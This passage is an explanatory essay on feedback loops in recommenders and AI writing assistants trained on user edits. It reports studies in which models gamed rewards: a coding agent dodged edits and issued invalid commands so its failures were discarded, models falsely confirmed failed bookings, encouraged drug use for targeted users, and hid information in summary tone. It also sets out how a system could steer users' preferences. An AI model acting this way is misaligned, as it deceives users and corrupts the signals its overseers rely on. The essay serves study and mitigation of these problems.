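If $\delta$ is positive, an item that she usually clicks on becomes more interesting to her, which makes the next click more likely. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a starting interest of 1, her chance of clicking would rise from 73% to 95% after about 280 showings. Jiang and colleagues prove that interest runs off to an extreme, in one direction or the other, under three main conditions:

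- The system keeps showing the item without limit.
- No single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount.
- Once interest is high enough, it rises on average by at least some fixed amount per showing, and once it is low enough, it falls in the same way.

They assume a single user, and that her interest in one item doesn't affect her interest in another. Under these conditions, the recommender controls only how fast interest moves. In their simulations, a system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed her favourites drove her interests to extremes much faster than one that chose at random, but even random recommendations eventually had this effect. As a remedy, they propose continually adding new items, so that the system never has to show any one of them too often.

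The result depends mostly on the third condition, which is an assumption about people that the theorem can't test. If people get bored, $\delta$ is negative, and a run of clicks lowers interest until they click less. About half the items in the simulation have a negative $\delta$, because the researchers drew it at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. The condition fails for these items, so interest in them would tend to return to the middle, although the researchers write that interest in every item goes to an extreme.

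Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, use almost the same model to study what else could stop the loop. They find that occasional resets of interest stop it, but random fluctuations don't. If interest grows by 0.005 per step on average and has a 1% chance at each step of being reset to a new starting value, their formula limits average interest to about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click. For an office worker, a new job or a new style guide might act as a reset.

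Field studies disagree about whether this happens. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the films the site recommended and the films users watched both became less varied over time. They also cite several studies of online news that found evidence against such narrowing. Bakshy and colleagues estimated in 2015 that Facebook users' own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to limit the political content they saw.

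Even a clear narrowing of people's choices would not show that their tastes had changed. In Chaney's simulation, users' choices narrowed while their tastes stayed the same, because they favoured whatever was at the top of the list. To detect a change of taste, researchers would have to see what people choose when the system is not ranking the options, just as they need unaided text to detect the influence of a draft.

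### When users settle for the default text

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, apply similar reasoning to AI-written text. The users in their model have fixed preferences and understand the AI perfectly, so any effect comes only from effort, not from anchoring or a change of taste.

In the model, a user's preference is a single number, $\theta$, such as how long she wants an email to be. The AI knows how preferences vary across the population but not what this user wants. She can tell it, more or less precisely, and the AI receives a noisy version of her preference, $s$. It then writes

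$$\text{output} = \kappa s + (1-\kappa)\mu_A,$$

where $\mu_A$ is its default and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is higher when her message is more precise. She picks the precision that minimises the expected squared mismatch between the output and $\theta$, plus a cost $\lambda$ for each unit of information she provides. She can also write the text alone, at a fixed cost, and get exactly what she wants.

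Suppose people want emails of 60 words on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Castro and colleagues often illustrate their results with $\lambda = 1$, which here means that users mind conveying a unit of information as much as they mind a mismatch of 20 words. If everyone uses the AI, the 61% of users who want between 43 and 77 words accept the 60-word default. Someone who wants 100 words explains this in some detail and gets about 91 on average. People just inside the default range, who want 44 or 76 words, get the largest mismatches because they don't find it worth the effort to ask for a different length.

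In the next round, the AI treats the distribution of these outputs as the distribution of what people want, although it is narrower. It therefore gives less weight to a vague request for an unusual length. Users have to be more precise to get the same result, and some give up. Castro and colleagues prove that if preferences have an upper and a lower limit, as email lengths surely do, and everyone uses the AI, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If preferences have no limits, some users always find it worthwhile to ask for something different, so the outputs never become identical in any finite number of rounds, although their variance may still shrink towards zero.

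This differs from ordinary model collapse because it doesn't depend on sampling error or on an imperfect model. It also has different remedies:

- **Writing alone.** If users can do without the AI at a finite cost, the variance of outputs never falls below some positive level. In simulations it often went in cycles, as people with unusual preferences left, their texts made the next AI more varied, and they came back.
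- **Easier communication.** If the cost of explaining a preference falls fast enough, the outputs can recover all their variety. If it falls too slowly, they can become identical first, and the AI then ignores whatever users tell it.
- **Unusual human texts.** When 1% of each training set came from people with the most extreme preferences, the variance of outputs settled at 0.57, compared with 1 for the preferences themselves. When 50% came from people near the average, it settled at only 0.05.

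The last result suggests that the kind of fresh human text a developer collects matters, as well as the amount. The earlier calculations considered only the amount. A sample of typical emails mostly repeats what the model already writes. But these figures come from simulations with a single trait, and in practice a developer would also have to distinguish unusual preferences from mistakes.

Castro and colleagues' model probably overestimates the likelihood of the spiral for edited drafts, because it treats an edit only as information for the AI, which then writes the final text and pulls it towards its default. A real user can type the change herself, and deleting a sentence works just as well no matter how narrow the AI's training data have become.

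Suppose that editing the 60-word draft to exactly the length a user wants takes the same effort however large the change, and that the same 61% of users accept the draft unedited. The AI's default is still 60 words in the next round, because the lengths that people type are spread evenly around it. The same people accept it again, so the narrowing happens only once. The standard deviation falls only from 20 words to 18.6, so a developer who tracked only the variance of outputs would hardly notice that 61% of the emails are now exactly the same length.

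### Where editing differs from choosing

The exposure problem is less severe for edits because a user can write something that no draft contained. In the example with two films, the better film can disappear because nobody can choose it. An employee who wants an email to start with an apology can type one, and the next model can learn it. Developers still don't know how people would have edited drafts that the system never wrote, such as emails without the closing line.

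An edit also gives more information than a click, because it shows which words the user rejected and what she wanted in their place. A click on a film shows only that she preferred it to the others listed, or that it was near the top.

An untouched draft provides no such detail, and it may be even weaker evidence of preference than a click. The user has compared the draft only with the work of improving it, whereas someone who clicks on one of ten films has at least passed over nine others. If Superhuman's figure of 60% unedited drafts is typical, most of an assistant's records are untouched drafts, and the findings of recommender research on clicks apply fully to them.

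Anchoring probably carries over to edits of AI drafts, but the 17% figure does not. Choosing three stars takes no more effort than choosing four, so effort can't explain why a displayed rating influences the ratings people give. Editing a draft does take effort, which adds to any anchoring. But people may have firmer views about what an email should say than about how many stars a comedy deserves, and they can check some of the email's contents against the facts. The rating experiments don't show how these differences balance out.

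In one respect, drafts fit the theory of self-reinforcing interest better than films do, because they can repeat the same material. Most people watch a film once, and a video site can keep adding new ones, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. But there are only so many ways to end an email, and the same closing line can appear in every email an employee sends, hundreds of times a year. Repetition could make her fond of the line, in which case her edits will reinforce the model's habit of using it. It could also make her sick of the line, in which case she will start deleting it and the next model will learn from the deletions.

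## When a system gains by making its users easier to satisfy

In the closing-line example, the model gained nothing when the employees came to want the line. But a system can gain from influencing its users if training rewards drafts that people edit less, because such training rewards anything that reduces edits, whether or not the emails get better.

When the draft promised the parcel by Friday, the employee changed it to Monday because the courier had phoned. The assistant could have avoided that edit without knowing about the call. It could have left out the date, or offered no draft at all. It could have added "I have just checked with the courier", so that she trusted the date and sent it. Or it could have drafted her emails with vague promises for months, until she no longer thought customers needed a date. Each of these would look like an improvement in an edit log.

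The evidence for these possibilities is uneven. One company has described how its live product learned to avoid edits, and several studies show that training on approval can make models mislead people. A sound argument and some simulations support the possibility of a gradual change in what users want, but there is no known case in a writing assistant.

### Avoiding work that users could edit

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on live users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change whenever she types or moves the cursor, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. In a simplified version of their reward, an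 accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Below a 25% chance of acceptance, the model does best by showing nothing. (The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it could lead to further ones elsewhere in the code.)

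Cursor wanted this behaviour because wrong suggestions are distracting and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped showing ones they would have rejected.

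The acceptance rate alone wouldn't reveal this. If the model had made half as many suggestions with the same 28% improvement in acceptance rate, programmers would have accepted 36% fewer in total. Setting the threshold also requires judging how annoying a wrong suggestion is compared with typing the code. An earlier filter in GitHub Copilot apparently hid suggestions only when their estimated chance of acceptance was below 15%.

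Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, in a very fast version of the retraining loop, with a result it didn't intend. Composer carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, trains on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

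Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no reason to return to editing, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer also learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded records that contained them. The company fixed this by keeping those records and counting them as failures.

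Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will complain, so each trick becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for a coding agent that keeps asking questions. But by their own account, the company discovered the questions through its monitoring, after users' responses had already trained Composer to ask them. The argument also depends, as they acknowledge, on the reward capturing what users want. It is weaker when users don't notice a trick or have stopped minding it.

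Success measures can have the same gap as rewards. In a live comparison, edits from an improved version of Composer remained in users' code 2.28% more often. An agent could get the same result by avoiding difficult edits, because easy ones are more likely to last. But dissatisfied follow-up messages also fell by 3.13%, which makes that explanation less likely.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports both the acceptance rate and the number of characters that users accept and keep, which excludes code they later delete. If the second measure is a total and not an average per suggestion, a model can't raise it by making fewer suggestions, as it can with the acceptance rate, but it might raise it by suggesting more than users need.

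The developer of a writing assistant could count the work people do when there is no draft. The employee changed eight words in the parcel draft, but without it she would have had to type the whole email. A log that covers only edits to drafts would record eight changes if she had the draft and none if she typed the email herself.

### Winning approval by misleading the user

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each round used ratings of the latest version, so the experiment covered the whole retraining loop, but other language models played the users.

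In one scenario, the user asked for help booking something, such as a flight. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In another scenario, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user would reward this.

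The model learned to give harmful advice even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it. It recognised those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else, so a developer who looked only at averages would easily miss the problem. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also changed little.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect even when they made up 75% of it. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, the filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model talked users out of booking instead, and the filter was worse at recognising that.

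These experiments used small models, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that misleading or harmful answers would earn high ratings. The results therefore show what training can produce when users give such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

The first evidence from real people came from paid evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 45 people to judge a model's answers before and after it had been trained for approval. Thirty-five had three minutes to check each answer about a long text, and the other ten, all students, had ten minutes to check each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by up to 24 points for the texts and by 18 for the programs.

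For programs, the researchers rewarded the model only for passing the two easiest tests, which they chose because people had mostly used simple tests in a pilot study. The training included no instruction to deceive anyone, but the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code was less readable. Both changes would probably also reduce how much users edit, because users don't correct errors they haven't found, and unreadable code is harder to change.

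A similar problem later occurred in a live product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Test users liked the new version, and the company released it although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update within days.

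This case partly supports Cursor's argument, because users exposed the problem quickly. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that its chief executive acknowledged was also too flattering. That version had been in use for about a month. Users may therefore be much better at noticing a sudden change than a mild or gradual one.

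More recent evidence comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Users rated the flagged conversations more highly than average.

Ratings were lower when people realised that something had gone wrong. Some users had sent AI-written messages in personal disputes and then told the assistant they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These conversations had ratings well below average. But when users seemed to have accepted a false belief and acted on it, ratings were above average, presumably because most of them still held the belief.

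An edit log would reveal even less about the messages that people regretted. Many users seem to have sent these messages exactly as the assistant wrote them, so the log would contain no edits to them and would not record the regret that came later.

These results have limits. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe distortion was possible in fewer than one in 1,000. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful influence, and it didn't strongly favour or avoid the harmful answers. A broader reward can apparently offset some of the bias in users' ratings, which fits OpenAI's account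 of what went wrong when it gave ratings more weight.

### Changing what the user wants

A system could also lower edit cost by causing an induced preference shift. The argument that training would favour this has four premises:

1. Training favours drafts that lead to fewer edits.
2. Some preferences take fewer edits to satisfy than others.
3. Drafts can move users towards preferences that take fewer edits.
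4. Training gives a draft credit for edits that it saves later, and not only for its own.

If all four are true, training favours drafts that change users' preferences whenever the later savings exceed the cost of causing the change.

Suppose a user writes letters in her own style, and the assistant's drafts in that style need 20 edits each. The assistant could instead push a standard template. She dislikes it at first and makes 40 edits to each of the first ten letters. By then she is used to the template and adopts it as her own style. Later letters need only five edits each, because the assistant can easily reproduce the template.

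After $n$ letters, with $n$ above ten, pushing the template has cost $400 + 5(n-10)$ edits, compared with $20n$ for following her style. Pushing is cheaper when

$$400 + 5(n-10) < 20n, \quad \text{or} \quad n > 23.3.$$

It therefore pays from the 24th letter on.

| Letters written | Total edits if the assistant follows her style | Total edits if it pushes the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
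| 10 | 200 | 400 |
| 23 | 460 | 465 |
| 24 | 480 | 470 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 850 |

Developers often give later results less weight in training. If each letter counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the letters go on indefinitely, pushing pays only if the weighted savings exceed the weighted cost:

$$15\,\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} > 20\,\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.946. With a lower value, the savings come too late to matter.

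Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a user with two possible sets of preferences. The system can switch the user from the first set to the second, but not back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, causing the switch is the best strategy over a long enough period. In their main example, a user objects to conspiracy theories until the system has shown him some, and then wants more. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows them and gains 100 each time after that, so the strategy yields a net gain from the third step.

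The first two premises are easy to accept for an assistant that trains on edit cost. Experiments in which biased drafts changed people's stated opinions give some support to the third, but they didn't test whether people move towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The fourth premise is the least certain. The three training signals described earlier score each draft by its own edits. A system trained on longer sequences would also have to discover the strategy, which is difficult when the first ten attempts all make things worse. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but the training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. They blame their training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. Ten steps would also be too few in the template example, where pushing has led to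 twice as much editing as not pushing by the tenth letter.

### If preferences hardly move

Perhaps most users would never adopt the template and would go on making 40 edits to every letter. Suppose the assistant pushes it for ten letters, then returns to the user's own style if she hasn't adopted it. Each attempt costs 200 extra edits, and a success saves 15 edits on every later letter. If a share $a$ of users adopt the template, pushing pays over $n$ letters when

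$$15a(n-10) > 200.$$

If users each write 100 letters, the system gains by steering them toward the template when more than about 15% of them adopt it. If they each write 1,000, the threshold drops to 1.3%. A system can therefore gain from trying to change preferences that hardly move on average, if users keep the assistant for years.

The assistant would do even better if it could tell in advance who would adopt the template. The result with the 2% of simulated users suggests that an assistant can learn to identify such people through training, at least when the reward comes quickly. A stronger reason for doubt is that new habits may not last. The user has to keep using the template for at least 14 letters before there is a net saving, and a new job or a new manager might end the habit sooner.

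### Whether myopic training removes the motive

Myopic training credits each output only with its immediate result. In the template example, pushing the template leads to 40 edits on the first letter instead of 20. Fewer edits on later letters don't count in its favor, so the system never learns to push it.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a form of myopic training designed to keep some of the benefits of planning. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful each step is likely to be later, and this judgement becomes part of the immediate reward. For example, the overseer could reward a writing assistant for asking a user how she likes to end her letters, even though answering takes her a moment now.

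In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With myopic training, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The overseer's judgement can't depend on what actually happens later. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. When they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of letting a fixed model finish the task, the trained model again learned to cheat, conveying nationality through the tone of the summary. A developer who judged drafts by the edits users made months later would likewise bring back the model's incentive to make users easier to satisfy.

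Myopic training also doesn't prevent tricks that are rewarded immediately, such as flattering the user, inventing a call to the courier or not providing a draft. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with other methods. They didn't recommend it for 2025 systems, because the risks were still limited and the method can prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee.

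Carroll and colleagues add that myopia can encourage harmful influence. A clickbait headline gets a click today but damages the reader's trust, and only a system that counts later visits has an incentive to avoid it. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the April 2025 update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change could well reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But it also makes the fourth premise true, because users' later satisfaction depends partly on what they have come to want.

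Even if training is myopic, developers choose between versions of a model, and this choice can still favour versions that make users easier to satisfy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem in small simulations. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn that behaviour. Changing the method can reveal the incentive, even when the measure of success stays the same.

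In their main test, a learner that cooperates loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and the researchers' basic learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on the current round, but in large groups the learners often came to cooperate, because those that happened to do so scored better and were copied.

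Companies make similar selections when they test two versions of a product on different groups of users. Suppose one version of the letter assistant follows each user's style and another happens to overuse the template. Users write five letters a week. After two weeks, the version that follows their style is ahead, with 20 edits per letter against 40. After twelve weeks, the template version is ahead, with an average of about 11 against 20. If the developer excludes the first two weeks to let users get used to the new version, the template version's average falls to five, against 20. The longer test seems more careful, but it selects the version that changed users' preferences, even though nobody intended that change and neither version learned to cause it.

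The April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows that companies select versions partly on people's later behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had several candidates, and the one it released stood out because test users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A version that changed users' preferences could have won the same comparison, though the result doesn't show that this one did, since people may return to a flattering chatbot because they already like flattery.

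Krueger and colleagues also found that some learners cooperated even without selection between versions. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a common method, a learner that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated most of the time. This happened because cooperation in its data tended to appear alongside the reward from earlier cooperation, since a learner that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous round too.

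Edit logs can contain the same correlation. In the twelve-week test, the template letters average about 11 edits, because most of them went to people who had already adopted the template. Letters in users' own styles average 20. A model trained on this log to predict edits, without information about each user's history, would predict that the template needs fewer edits for everyone. Myopic training on those predictions would then push the template on new users, although they make 40 edits per letter when they receive it.

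Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so the later benefits of one learner's actions go to the next learner to arrive. This mostly worked in their simple tests, but it didn't work well in their simulated news recommender, where showing people an article increases their interest in similar ones.

Alternating between versions might fail for the template too. Suppose a user gets drafts from the two versions of the letter assistant in turn. Once she has adopted the template, its drafts need five edits, while drafts in her old style need many more. Both versions are tested on the changed user, but the change favours the version that uses the template.

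### Whether the cheaper style is a reasonable choice

The user in the example might be better off with the template. She saves effort from the 24th letter on, and people often adopt a standard format and are glad they did. If she now likes the template, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

The answer depends on which of her preferences count. A template letter needs five edits by her new preferences but 40 by her old ones, and by that older standard she has stopped making most of the edits it needs. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement a system should follow, such as the user's initial, current or final preferences. They conclude that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful.

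One of their cautious rules accepts a system only if the user would rate it at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences she could come to have. Pushing the template would probably fail this test under her old preferences. But a good writing course that changed her taste might fail too, and in some of their examples the only system the rule accepts is one that does nothing.

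A more practical test is for the assistant to offer her the template before the first letter and explain that it will save her effort. If she accepts, she avoids the ten letters in which she would have struggled against it. If asking takes almost no effort, pushing the template without asking has an advantage only with users who would refuse it, and it overrides a choice they could have made. Some of those users might later be glad of the change, so a refusal doesn't prove that the template is worse for them. But the developer then needs evidence other than a falling edit rate, because the rate would also fall if users had merely given in.

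### Drift and steering

Users' preferences can also drift, meaning that they change without the system having any incentive to change them. This happened in the closing-line example, where the developer used plain imitation. In steering, training or selection favours certain outputs because of how they change users, so users move towards preferences that earn the system a higher score.

Drift and steering can look the same in a log, but an experiment can separate them by removing the incentive to steer. In the simulated news recommender, readers' interests drifted even when the researchers did not select between versions, because the simulation assumes that exposure changes interests. With selection, interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, those under selection caused a larger change at the same level of accuracy. This additional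 change is evidence of steering.

A developer could run a similar comparison between an assistant whose training and selection ignore later edits and one whose training or selection takes them into account. If both groups of users changed equally, the cause would probably be drift. If users of the second assistant moved further towards styles that need little editing, that would suggest steering.

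Myopic training can remove a motive for steering, but it does not stop drift. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. They often prefer just removing the incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument.

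## Penalising changes in preference that the system causes

Besides removing the incentive to steer users, a developer could estimate how far a system moves them and count that as a cost in training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out a way to do this and tested it on simulated users. It has four steps:

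1. Learn from past records how users' preferences move in response to what they see.
2. Simulate how a new version of the system would move them, before releasing it.
3. Compare the simulated change with safe shifts, which are courses of preference change that the designers accept.
4. Add the comparison to the training objective.

### Forecasting a shift before release

At each step $t$, the recommender shows a list of items, $s_t$, and the user picks one, $x_t$. The records don't include her preferences, $u_t$. Carroll and colleagues describe items and preferences as vectors (lists of numbers) and measure her engagement with the item she picks by the product $u_t^{\top} x_t$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way.

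To work back from choices to preferences, they assume a formula for how people choose:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u_t}.$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the list, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks what she likes. If $\beta$ is zero, she picks at random. A neural network takes her earlier lists and choices as input and predicts her next preferences. Training adjusts the network until the formula, applied to these predictions, gives a high probability to the choices people actually made.

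To test a new recommender, the developer has it produce a list, uses the network to predict the user's choice from it, adds both to the user's history and repeats. The forecast is the average over many such runs. The new recommender will create histories that aren't in the old records, so the method works best when those records come from many different recommenders.

Existing users' preferences are harder to forecast because the old system may already have changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

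### Safe shifts and the objective

The designers name a few courses of preference change that they trust and treat large departures from them as suspect, so they don't have to define a bad change. Carroll and colleagues use two such courses. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences, $u_0$. They call this very crude, because people often change their minds for ordinary reasons.

The other is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who could see and consider everything available. No such user exists, so the researchers use $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, the preferences a user would develop if the recommender picked its lists at random.

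They then define the distance between the preferences that a recommender $\pi$ causes and a safe course as

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Both terms measure the value of the items the user picked under $\pi$. The first uses the preferences she has after using $\pi$, and the second uses those she would have had on the safe course. If the films she picked are worth 8 by the first set of preferences and 3 by the second, the distance is 5.

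The objective is total engagement minus a penalty for each distance:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi}\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}}).$$

The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much each departure costs. Substituting the definition of $D$ and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1 (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_0 + \nu_2 (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

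The penalty is therefore equivalent to scoring each item by a weighted average of its value under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had with random lists. In the experiments, all three had equal weight ($\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$).

### What the penalty did to simulated users

In the simulation, preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130°. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were around 80° or 270°, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting preferences there. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see, and they expected more of whatever was common in the current list.

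The records contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues trained the user models on 7,500 of them and used the rest to check the models. They then trained recommenders either myopically or with reinforcement learning over the whole trajectory. At first, this training used the true rules by which the simulated users changed. The table shows total engagement, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

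| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the items scored slightly below zero by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, that score rose to 6.21, while engagement by current preferences fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

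The penalised recommender also suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones. This makes the distance from the initial preferences negative, which the objective rewards. A system trained this way could keep giving people what they used to like after their preferences have changed.

Some of the success was built in, because training maximised the sum of the same three scores that the researchers used to judge the result. The experiment shows that a system can learn to give up engagement to stay close to the chosen baselines, but whether this makes users better off depends on the baselines.

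Real developers don't know exactly how their users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with the user model they had learned from the records. They then tested the resulting recommenders on the original simulated users. Without the penalty, the recommender scored 6.40 by current preferences and −1.24 by initial ones. With it, the scores were 5.48 and 5.61, so the penalty worked almost as well as before.

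The learned model was much less reliable as a safety check. It estimated the sum of the three scores for the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one was close, at 15.15 against a true sum of 15.52. It still ranked the two correctly, which is enough for choosing between them, but a developer who released any version with an estimated sum above 5 would have released the harmful one.

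The paper states several further limits:

- The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by changing preferences, and not every real product will have this property.
- Real people also change their preferences because of what they learn about the world. Capturing this might take far more data, and more varied data.
- The method depends on the assumed formula for how people choose. In the tests, a wrong formula also predicted choices less well, which could warn a developer.
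- "Preferences" here means whatever drives the next choice, which may differ from what the user wants in the long run.

No known study applies the whole method to a language model. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical proposal, comes close to the method's central idea. It would limit how far an AI system moves people's preferences compared with a reference policy, both at each step and in total. The limit on the total matters for an assistant that someone uses every day, because a shift too small to notice in one email can add up to a large one over a thousand.

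### A version for edited drafts

The method could be adapted to edits, though this is only a proposal. The draft takes the place of the list, the edited text takes the place of the choice, and low edit cost takes the place of engagement. Let $c(y, u)$ be the number of edits that a user with preferences $u$ would make to draft $y$. The assistant would then learn to minimise

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[c(y_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, c(y_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, c(y_t, u_t^{\text{safe}})\right],$$

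where $u_t$ stands for her current preferences, $u_0$ for her initial ones, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for those she would have had without the assistant's influence.

In the letter-template example, each template letter takes the user 40 edits until she adopts the template after ten letters, and five from then on. A letter in her own style takes 20. Suppose the developer uses only her initial preferences as a baseline, and adds to each letter's score $\nu$ times the edits it would need by those preferences. A template letter would always need 40, so each letter after the tenth scores $5 + 40\nu$ with the template and $20 + 20\nu$ in her own style, where lower is better. The assistant never gains by pushing the template if $\nu$ is 0.75 or more. A smaller $\nu$ only delays the point at which it gains by changing her preferences. With $\nu = 0.5$, pushing the template gives a lower total score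 from the 71st letter, instead of from the 24th with no penalty.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows how many edits a template letter would need to match the user's old preferences. Once the user has adopted the template, the logs don't contain those edits, so the developer has to estimate three things.

- **How preferences turn into edits.** This replaces the formula for how people choose, and it has to allow for users who keep text they don't like. If the developer assumes that an untouched draft satisfied the user, a busy month will look like a change in her taste.
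- **How drafts change preferences.** The developer needs users who received different drafts over a long period, because one email won't show a gradual change.
- **What the user would otherwise have wanted.** One possible baseline is unaided text from people who go on writing without drafts. Another is the edits people make to randomly varied drafts, which correspond to Carroll's random lists.

The choice between these baselines can matter a lot. In the version of the closing-line example where preferences change, the number of employees who want the line rises from 20 to 43 out of 100 over ten rounds. Suppose a comparison group of 100 receives drafts that include the line half the time, at random. In each round, 5% of its indifferent members come to want the line, so 40 members want it after ten rounds. Compared with that group, the assistant seems to have changed only three people's minds,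 whereas it changed 23 compared with a group that never saw a draft.

Random drafts would be a better baseline if they varied more. If each draft used one of ten endings, so that people saw this line only a tenth of the time, about 25 of them would want it after ten rounds. But some would have come to want one of the other nine endings.

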